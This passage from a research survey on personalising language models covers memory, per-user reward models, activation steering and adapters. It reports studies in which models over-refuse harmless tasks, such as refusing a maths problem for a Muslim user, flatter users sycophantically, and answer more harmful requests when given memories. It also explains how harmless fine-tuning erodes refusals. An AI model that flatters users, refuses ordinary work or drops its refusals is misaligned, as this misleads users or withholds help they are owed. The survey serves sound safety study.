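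Some newer systems also learn how to manage the memory. Luo and colleagues list MemRL (2026), which uses feedback to learn which remembered strategies have worked, and MemEvolve (2025), in which the agent adjusts its memory structure and retrieval settings over time. Two users of such a system with identical stored facts could receive different answers because the system has learned to retrieve different facts for each. Reading the stored facts would therefore no longer show either user everything the system had adapted.

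### Scoring answers for one user

A developer can also leave the model's input unchanged, have the model write several answers, and then pick the one that suits the user. This requires a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a score.

Developers normally train one reward model for everybody. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person chooses, and adjust the scores to fit the choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone chooses answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

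$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If half the users like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the best fit gives both kinds the same score, which suits nobody.

In variational preference learning, the score also depends on the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that turns a few of a user's choices into a list of numbers, $z$. The reward model then computes $r(x,y,z)$. All users share the encoder and reward model, and only $z$ differs between them. More precisely, the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for $z$, and a wider range means more uncertainty about the user. Poddar and colleagues envisage a new user answering two to eight survey questions.

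Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, some of whom preferred the more helpful answer and others the more honest one. A single reward model predicted the users' choices 49.8% of the time, and the version with $z$ did so 74.8% of the time. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers had removed the cases where the users agreed, so a single reward model was unlikely to do better than chance.

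The method can also fail in a way that isn't obvious. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that the reward model sometimes does not use $z$ and gives every user the same scores. To test for this, Kim and Kim swap the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. The average value of $z$ changes sign if the system is working and hardly moves if it has failed.

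Other researchers build the user's reward from shared parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores one quality of an answer, and the weight $w_{u,k}$ determines how much that quality counts for user $u$. Suppose there are two qualities, brevity and warmth. A blunt answer scores 3 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a gentle one scores 1 and 3. If Ruth's weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, the blunt answer's total is 2.4 and the gentle one's is 1.4, so the formula predicts that she will choose the blunt one 73% of the time. For a user with the opposite weights, the totals are 0.6 and 2.6, and the predicted chance of choosing the blunt answer is 12%. In practice, a program learns the qualities from data, and they may not have such clear names.

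Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimate these weights by asking the user 10 to 20 questions. They pick each new pair of answers so that the user's choice reveals as much as possible about the weights that are still uncertain. In their test with real people, the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine the two approaches. They represent each user as a range of possible tastes, compare it with shared patterns of preference and calculate the weights in a single pass, without training anything for a new user. This helps when data are scarce, as in PRISM, one of their datasets, where the average user had 5.7 conversations.

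The choice of qualities matters for safety. Shenfeld and colleagues describe earlier work that splits preferences into aspects such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factuality, and related methods that give each user a different mixture of rewards. If harmlessness is one of the qualities, it becomes a term in a weighted sum, with the weakness described earlier. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the weights add up to 1, so increasing the weight on brevity because Ruth values it would reduce the weight on at least one other quality, possibly harmlessness.

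### From scores to answers

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use a personal reward model. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, where the shared model writes, say, 16 candidate answers and the system returns the one that Ruth's reward model scores highest. This leaves the shared model unchanged, and the system can't select an answer that the model didn't write. But each extra candidate is another chance for the model to make a mistake. If the model answers a certain harmful request 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates is harmful is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. Ruth would receive a harmful candidate only if her reward model scored it above the refusals.

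A system can also apply the reward while the model is writing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the system raises the probability of continuations that score well for the user. The model's weights stay the same, but it can produce sentences it would rarely have written otherwise. *EXACT* (2026) uses a related method that learns explicit attributes of a user's preferences from pairs of answers and applies them during generation.

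Developers can instead train the assistant on the personal rewards. They could train a separate model for every user, or only a small user-specific part. Poddar and colleagues train one shared model on many values of $z$, which it takes as an extra input. This training rewards the model for behaving differently with different people, although all users share the same weights.

All these uses depend on how well the scores reflect what people want, and current reward models are not very good at this. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that the scores of several trained reward models had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is partly because even trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so a single judge may be the wrong standard for an individual's taste.

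### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. Steering changes these numbers while the model is writing. *FleetPilot* (2026) describes the basic form, which adds a vector at one layer:

$$h' = h + \gamma\,\Delta_u$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\Delta_u$ is a direction associated with the user, and $\gamma$ is the strength. The system stores $\Delta_u$ and $\gamma$ and does not change the weights.

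A developer could find a direction for Ruth by running the model on dry replies and on ordinary replies to the same questions, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting the ordinary average from the dry one. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for dry replies and (1, 3) for ordinary ones. The direction would be (1, −2). Steering with a strength of 0.5 would add half of this direction to an activation, so (4, 4) would become (4.5, 3), and the remaining layers would use the new values. *SteerX* (2025) describes methods that derive the direction from a user's past requests and the user's own replies to them.

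The approach relies on evidence that language models represent some concepts roughly as directions in their activations. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) cites earlier work that used such directions to change the sentiment, topic and truthfulness of a model's text, so steering can affect more than style.

The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) stores directions and a strength for each of five kinds of preference, and keeps updating them after feedback from the user. A preference without recent support fades because the system repeatedly multiplies its strength by a decay factor. If the factor were 0.9, about a third of the strength would remain after ten steps. Setting a strength to zero removes its effect immediately and is much easier than retraining a model.

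A fixed direction applies in every conversation, but Ruth may want a dry reply about boiling eggs and a kinder one when a friend has died. *FleetPilot* computes a direction for each request from relevant parts of the user's history, and also adds retrieved history to the input as text. It warns that treating a preference as a linear direction is an approximation. Increasing the direction's strength may not steadily increase the intended effect, and the difference between two sets of replies may contain more than the intended preference. If the dry replies in Ruth's set also left out safety warnings, the direction might encode both the dryness and the omission.

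### Per-user adapters

A per-user adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on one user's data and added to a shared model. Tan and colleagues call their version One PEFT Per User. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves nearly all of a model's weights fixed during training.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights, or matrices. For an input $x$, which here means a list of activations and not the user's request, an ordinary layer computes $W_0x$. The standard kind of adapter, called LoRA, changes this to

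$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The shared matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. Matrix $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers (eight in the experiment by Tan and colleagues), and $B$ expands them back to full length. The experiment used Llama-2-7B, where each adapted matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. $A$ and $B$ have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the matrix they modify.

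Tan and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, using about 4.2 million weights per user, or 0.06% of the model. At two bytes per weight, each user's adapter takes up roughly 8 megabytes, while a separate copy of the full model would take about 13 gigabytes. When a user asks something, the system loads that user's adapter and adds its contribution at each adapted matrix.

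To train the adapter, a program shows the model items from the user's history and adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that the model better predicts the user's responses. If the history contains only texts, such as old tweets, the program trains the model to predict the next piece of text. This can teach an assistant to write like the user, but the user may prefer to read a different style. Ruth, for example, may send long, rambling messages and still want short, dry replies. To teach the adapter her preference, a developer would need examples of replies that she liked or had shortened herself.

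In the film-tagging task, the adapter alone raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. With four relevant items from the person's history in its input, the model reached 62.2% without the adapter and 64.5% with it. The adapter therefore helped much less when the model already had good examples.

Tan and colleagues also removed the most relevant items from each person's history. In the citation task, accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while accuracy with an adapter stayed at 68.3%. This fits their claim that adapters capture general habits and depend less on finding a close match. However, the task had only 123 questions, so the final gap between the two methods was seven answers.

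Training an adapter for every user takes time, and the adapter becomes outdated as the user changes. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes PER-PCS, which avoids further training by assembling a user's adapter from pieces of other users' adapters. A newer approach, described in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), generates the adapter directly from a user's profile with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights.

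The Profile-to-PEFT system first summarises the user's history and adds items relevant to the current request. It converts this text into an embedding, from which the hypernetwork computes matrices $A$ and $B$ for each chosen place in the model. This takes 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 19 to 23 seconds to train an adapter. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, but developers need to do it only once.

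Models with generated adapters averaged 58.0% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for individually trained adapters and 50.5% for the unadapted model. Putting the user's full history into the input gave 57.5%, but each answer took more than ten times as long. In a separate test on users unlike those in the training data, accuracy was 58.1% with the user's own profile, 57.0% with a random one and 53.2% without an adapter, so much of the improvement there apparently did not come from information about the individual.

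Users can also correct a generated adapter, whose weights they cannot read, by editing the profile it is generated from. If Ruth's profile says "prefers short, dry replies", she can change that sentence and the system can compute a new adapter within a second. With a trained adapter, no single weight represents that preference, so she would have to change the training examples and retrain it.

### The methods compared

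| Method | What changes | Can the user read and edit it? | How it could affect the common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and profiles | Text in the input, or numbers in a soft prompt | Yes for text, if the product shows it; a soft prompt can only be deleted or retrained | The model processes them together with the system prompt and the request, so they can change how it interprets either |
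| Memory | Stored facts and the selection placed in the input | Usually possible for stored facts; harder for learned retrieval settings | Harmless facts can change how the model interprets a harmful request, and the selection differs from one request to the next |
| User-specific reward model | Scores that select or guide answers, or train the model | Users can change their choices, but the resulting numbers may have no clear meaning | A harmful answer may score higher than a refusal; training on the scores can also change the model's weights |
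| Steering | Activations while the model is writing | Users could adjust a labelled strength, but they can't read the direction | A direction meant for style may also change activations involved in refusing |
| Per-user adapter | Extra weights added to the shared ones | Not readable; users can delete it, retrain it or, if the system generates it, edit the profile | The extra weights act on every request, including harmful ones, and may counteract safety training |

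## Do memories and user profiles weaken a language model's safety behaviour?

Profiles and memories leave a language model's weights unchanged, but they can still affect whether it refuses a harmful request. In the main experiment on this question, five models from 2024 and 2025 all answered harmful requests more often when they had memories of ordinary conversations. In a later test, by contrast, newer models refused more tasks when given a short biography of the user, including harmless ones. Stored memories also make many models more inclined to agree with the user, which is a different safety problem.

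### Harmful answers with and without memory

Guo and colleagues built PS-Bench, the test behind the GPT-4o figures given earlier, to isolate the effect of ordinary memories. They took the chat histories of ten fictional people from an existing research collection. These people talk about their routines, hobbies, jobs and plans, and say nothing harmful. Five memory systems stored the histories, each in its own format. MemOS and MemU, for example, wrote short summaries of what the user does and likes, while A-Mem kept individual remarks with keywords attached. For every request, the system retrieved three memories and added them to the model's input.

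The 750 harmful requests included 100 in each of seven categories, such as self-harm, abuse, financial crime and sexual content, and 50 that asked for private data. Each model received the requests without any memories and then with the memories of each of the ten people. The table gives the average harmful-answer rate across the eight categories, with the lowest and highest results among the five memory systems.

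| Model | Without memory | With memory | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 138–244% |

The relative increases can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers more than tripled with one memory system, partly because it started low. In absolute terms, its rate rose by 12 to 22 percentage points, compared with 10 to 15 for GPT-4o and 4 to 7 for GPT-4o-mini. Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, but with the memory system LDAgent it gave more (30.9% against 28.6%). A developer who chose between them using a test without memory could therefore pick the model that is less safe with memory.

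The effect of memory varied widely by topic. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 1% of self-harm requests harmfully without memory and between 20% and 40% with it. GPT-4o-mini's rate for abuse was 52% without memory and hardly changed with it. The requests also vary in severity. The set includes insults and unqualified medical advice, so GPT-4o's rate of 14.5% doesn't measure how often it helps with serious crimes. On AdvBench, a separate set of openly harmful instructions, memories of one of the ten people raised the rate from 1.4% to 5.8%.

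More information about the user made the results worse. For GPT-4o-mini with MemOS, the rate was 26.4% with one retrieved memory, 28.7% with three and 31.9% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the three memories raised it to 35.4%. The increase was especially large for self-harm, from 21.8% to 33.0%.

The effect also differed from person to person. Guo and colleagues generated 1,986 further harmful requests, phrased to fit the lives of the ten people. Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of these harmfully without memory and 25.4% with it, averaged over three memory systems. For Deborah, who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, the rate rose from 15.8% to 37.1%. For Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine, it rose from 6.6% to 13.9%. Ten people are too few to show which traits matter, and each had different requests.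 Still, the large rise for Deborah is worrying because bereaved users who depend on an assistant have the greatest need for its safety rules.

### Why a harmless memory might matter

Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about the user make a harmful request look innocent. In one of their examples, a user had often talked about hiking, and the model treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

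To test this explanation, the researchers added conversations on a single theme (money troubles, depression, illness, loneliness or irritability) to some of the histories and repeated the same harmful requests. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the added theme, and elsewhere the rate stayed about the same or fell. This fits intent legitimation well, because the theme should have made little difference if memories merely distracted the model from its safety training. However, the researchers tried each theme on only two people, chosen because their existing histories suited it, so the effect of the theme is hard to separate from the effect of the person.

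Some of the retrieved memories fit the explanation less well. For one request about self-harm, Mem0 retrieved a note that the user would take a look at a tip and another that they had learned lots of techniques, and it is hard to see how these could make the request look innocent. Yet Mem0 raised the harmful-answer rate on self-harm for all five models, so part of the effect may come from the mere presence of personal text in the input, whatever its content.

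The researchers also examined the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its activations on openly harmful and plainly harmless requests varied most along one direction, which also separated the two groups. Harmful test requests lay near the harmful group without memories, but moved towards the harmless group when A-Mem added them. The model apparently represented these requests as less harmful, although adding any harmless text to a request might move it the same way.

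Guo and colleagues then tried to counteract the effect. Before the assistant answers, a model checks which retrieved memories might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes the assistant a reminder, two to four sentences long, not to use personal information to excuse a harmful request. The memories stay in the input.

With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder cut the harmful-answer rate from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem. The rate without memory was 23.1%, so the reminder made the assistant with MemOS or MemU safer than the assistant without memory. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the evidence for intent legitimation, because the rate should have returned to about 23% if the reminder only cancelled the effect of the memories. A stern reminder probably makes the model refuse more often whatever it knows about the user. Giving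 the same reminder to the assistant without memory would show how large this effect is.

To measure the remedy's side effects, the researchers asked the assistant questions about the stored conversations and scored its answers out of 100. The score hardly changed for MemOS (44.2 before, 44.9 after) or MemU (34.7 before, 34.1 after). For A-Mem it fell from 30.0 to 24.4 in the main results, or to 21.2 in the appendix. The remedy also requires extra model calls, which take time and money. But this test can't measure whether the assistant has begun to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which is the more likely side effect of reminding it to refuse.

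### Weaknesses of the test

On a sample of 160 answers, the automatic classifier in PS-Bench agreed with human annotators 96.3% of the time. Errors at that rate are unlikely to produce a rise from 9% to 31%, but they might account for GPT-4o-mini's smallest increase of 3.7 points.

A more serious limitation is that every model had the same prompt, which told it to act as a personal assistant, reply in a natural, spoken tone, and use memories or personality details when appropriate. The stateless baseline had this prompt too, so the tone alone can't explain the difference. But an instruction to use memories has an effect only when there are memories, so it may account for some of the increase. A product with a more cautious prompt might do better.

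The histories were partly synthetic, and each harmful request stood alone instead of coming at the end of a conversation. The test could overstate the risk if real users have duller memories than the fictional ones. It could also understate the risk, because an assistant might store its own harmful answer as a memory, which could make the next one more likely. Guo and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which used misleading memories instead of true ones, reports that the harmful-answer rate rose from 71.6% to 87.8% over three rounds when users gave biased feedback.

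### Newer models and a short biography

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested several models from late 2025, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as agents that carried out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Each of the 176 tasks had a harmful and a harmless version. The user's message either contained only the task or began with a biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. In a third condition, the biography ended with a sentence saying that the user had a mental health condition.

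GPT-4o graded how fully the agent had completed each task. Without a biography, the average score on harmful tasks was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 10.1% for GPT 5.2, 23.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.9% for DeepSeek 3.2. Adding the biography generally lowered these scores a little and increased refusals, and adding the sentence about mental health often strengthened both effects. Some of these changes were no longer statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

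The models also did worse on the harmless tasks. GPT 5.2's score fell from 62.3% without the biography to 55.7% with it, and to 51.9% when the biography mentioned a mental health condition. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 59.5%, 50.7% and 44.6%. A user who mentions such a condition may therefore get noticeably less help with ordinary work, along with a small reduction in harm.

Improvements in newer models can't fully explain why PS-Bench and Yildirim's study found different effects, because both tested DeepSeek-V3.2. Memories more than doubled its harmful-answer rate in PS-Bench, whereas a biography lowered its score on Yildirim's harmful tasks. The kind of information probably matters too. The biography had nothing to do with the tasks, while a memory system is designed to select text that seems related to the request, and related text makes an innocent reading of the request plausible.

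None of these experiments covers a model released in 2026. Running PS-Bench with GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 would show how much newer models have improved. Some improvement is likely, given that the best models already scored low on Yildirim's harmful tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a low rate without memory and its rate still rose with memory.

### When the model knows who the user is

*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested whether a model's answers change when a profile gives only the user's identity, such as Christian, woman or senior citizen. The 31 identities tested covered age, religion, race, gender, disability, sexuality and political affiliation. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant and then stated the user's identity. The researchers measured safety as the percentage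 of unsafe requests the model did not answer, and usefulness as its accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Safety and accuracy both changed with the user's stated identity, and the direction depended on the model. Stating any identity made GPT-3.5 safer, though by different amounts, and lowered its accuracy on general knowledge, whereas it raised GPT-4o's accuracy. Models were typically safer when told that the user was a minor, and tended to be less safe when told that the user was non-binary. One model solved a maths problem about profit from renovating a house, but refused the same problem when told that the user was Muslim, on the grounds that the problem promoted illegal activity.

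Vijjini and colleagues call this personalisation bias and measure it as

$$PB(U) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim U}\left[\lVert f(u) - \mu(U)\rVert^2\right]},$$

where $U$ is the set of identities, $f(u)$ contains the model's safety and usefulness scores for identity $u$, and $\mu(U)$ is the average of those scores over all identities. Suppose a model has a safety score of 90 for one identity and 94 for another, with the same usefulness for both. The average safety score is 92, each identity is two points away from it, and the bias is 2. In the experiments the figure ranged from 1.45 for GPT-4o to 4.76 for Llama-2 70B.

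This formula measures only how much a model's safety differs between users, so if stating any identity lowered the safety score by exactly 20 points, the bias would be zero. The formula also counts every difference as bias, including extra caution with a minor, which most people would want. For the common rules, comparing scores with the stateless baseline is more informative. By that comparison, personal information made GPT-3.5 safer, whereas memories made all five models in PS-Bench less safe. Information about the user can also improve safety when evaluators judge whether an answer suits that particular person, as in a study that Luo and colleagues cite.

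Instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. Telling Llama-3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity lowered its bias from 3.53 to 1.84, but such prompts often made the model less useful overall. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lowered a Mistral model's bias from 3.60 to 3.27. Including user identities in that training lowered it to 3.17, so most of the small improvement came from the training itself.

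### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. Sycophancy seldom involves a forbidden subject, so refusal tests don't detect it. It can still break a common rule, because OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it. It can also leave users worse off than they were before the assistant adapted to them.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effect using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as whether the user had been wrong. They had adapted these from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault. They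 counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

Jain and colleagues found that, without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a memory profile, a summary that a program had extracted from one student's conversations, raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Including the full conversations raised the rate much less, by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT 5.1.

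The profile and the conversations had different effects, even though the profile contained nothing that wasn't in the conversations. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself, which strengthens the doubt about the single prompt in PS-Bench. Conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

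The participants were all students, and the memory profiles only approximated those in commercial products. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, considerably less than in PS-Bench. An effect of 45 points is too large to be explained by judging errors at that rate, but an effect of 4 or 5 points may not be.

Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but when the model had correctly inferred the participant's politics, the match was closer by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model can apparently flatter users while knowing little about them, but it has to know their outlook to adopt it.

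In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including several from late 2025, on questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs. The median failure rate was about 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 87.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in all of them. These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. If each answer had the same independent chance of failing, 26% would be enough to produce GPT-5.2's 59%.

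The test does show that such failures are still easy to find in newer models and that memories contribute to them. Sycophancy dropped substantially when Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories. They also measured how often models brought up personal facts in unrelated conversations. The median failure rate was 53%, though GPT-5.2's was only 4%. Replacing one user's memories with another's reduced these failures by a factor of 2 to 12.

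Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by showing the model only memories that closely resembled the question, and gradually made this requirement stricter. At the strictest setting, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions for which the assistant needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose the relevant memories instead, the assistant kept most of its usefulness, but sycophancy hardly changed. This kind of filter tends to let through a user's beliefs about the subject under discussion because they are relevant. The same problem would arise with intent legitimation, where the memories that match a harmful request seem to do the most damage.

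### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

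The update changed the shared model rather than adapting it to individual users, but it combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a very large-scale example of the weakness of a weighted sum. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and giving their approval more weight reduces the influence of other aims.

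OpenAI said it had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Willison (2025), a software developer who had been suspicious of ChatGPT's new memory feature, reasonably concluded from this that memory might be part of the problem but was not definitively its cause. OpenAI's statement is also compatible with later results from Jain and colleagues, who found that the effect of a memory profile ranged from nothing to 45 points depending on the model.

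OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

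## Does training a model on one user's data weaken its refusals, and can that be prevented?

Unlike storing memories or a profile, training on a user's data changes the weights that a model's refusals depend on, or adds to them if the user has a separate adapter.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) recounts that in that study, a few deliberately harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened it.

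Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that created PS-Bench, measured the effect in two models from 2024 in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained each model on harmless Alpaca examples, updating either all its weights or only an adapter. The table gives the harmful-answer rates.

| Model and training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
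| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all the weights also did much damage to the model's general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. When an adapter was trained instead, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples.

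The adapter results are more relevant to personalisation. Training on 100 harmless examples did not weaken either model's refusals, but training on 5,000 made Llama answer almost half of the harmful requests. Students in the study by Jain and colleagues sent about 90 queries each in two weeks. At that rate, a user would take roughly two years to produce 5,000 examples.

A good safety score before training also doesn't reliably predict a good one afterwards. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training on 256 examples, which cut its harmful-answer rate to zero. An adapter trained on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 24.5%, ten times that of the model without the extra safety training.

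How much training weakens refusals depends heavily on the subject of the training data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for a model on three harmless tasks. The model answered 66.0% of harmful requests after learning school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming and only 6.2% after judging whether film reviews were positive. Gan and colleagues likewise found that specialisation had weakened safety in models for mathematics and code, while their medical model was still well aligned.

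### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

One explanation for weakened refusals is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Alssum and colleagues treat refusing as the earlier skill and the user's task as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the error on the user's data, so the error on safety examples can rise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared how a model's weights moved during training with the direction they move when a model learns harmful answers. Training on harmless data pushed the weights steadily in that direction. For Qwen3-8B, a measure of safety fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were drifting fastest, then fell below 1 as the drift slowed. A developer who checked the model early in training could therefore have missed the larger drop.

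A second explanation is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If fine-tuning makes a helpful opening more likely, the rest of the answer tends to comply with the request too. Gan and colleagues attribute this explanation to later work by Qi and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues propose a third explanation, which they call disrupted safety routing. In their account, a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. To test this, they converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the network, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

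They also measured how sensitive the refusals were to small changes in each layer's weights. After 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had increased 11-fold in the final layer, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions had increased only 1.2-fold.

If the routing account is right, refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Without further training, starting each answer with a short apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

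These results count against the idea that fine-tuning erases what a model has learned about harmful requests. They are less useful for distinguishing the routing explanation from the one based on first words, because Guo and colleagues took their measurements inside the model at the first word of the answer. Both explanations may describe the same failure, since the first-words explanation concerns where it occurs in the answer and routing concerns where it occurs in the network. Starting the answer with an apology is also a weak test of whether the model retains this knowledge, because almost any language model would tend to continue an apology as a refusal.

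In another experiment, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model computes its next word directly from the final layer, so copying that layer nearly copies the safe model's answer.

A narrower version of the forgetting account is that the damage comes from a minority of training examples whose updates conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods, each to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After training on these sets, Llama still answered 52.7% and 66.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. They concluded that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

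That conclusion depends on how well the two methods rank the examples, and Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt the rankings. They trained adapters for the same Llama model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that versions of each method ranked as safest, and the harmful-answer rates were 26.7% and 38.9%. When they instead used the 1,000 safest examples from each of their own two rankings, the rates were 0.4% and 8.6%. So some harmless data seem to weaken refusals very little, at least when a developer trains only an adapter.

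### Replaying safety examples

If refusals fade because training no longer includes examples of them, a developer can keep including them. Alssum and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. They began with LLaMA2-7B, an older model without safety training, and taught it to refuse using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained adapters for mathematics and film reviews on 5,000 examples each, and for code on 10,000.

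Their most reliable method, Dark Experience Replay, starts before the user's training. The developer stores a small set of harmful requests, along with the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next piece of text in its refusals. Each training step then uses some of the user's examples and some of the stored ones, and minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big].$$

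$L_{\text{user}}$ is the error on the user's data, $z$ contains the stored scores for request $x$, and $f_\theta(x)$ the scores the model gives now. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the old scores. Storing scores preserves more than storing the text of a refusal would, because the scores also record how strongly the model preferred the refusal to other answers.

The table gives the results on harmless data, with the harmful-answer rate before the slash and the task score after it, both in per cent. It includes a projection method and two penalties, explained below.

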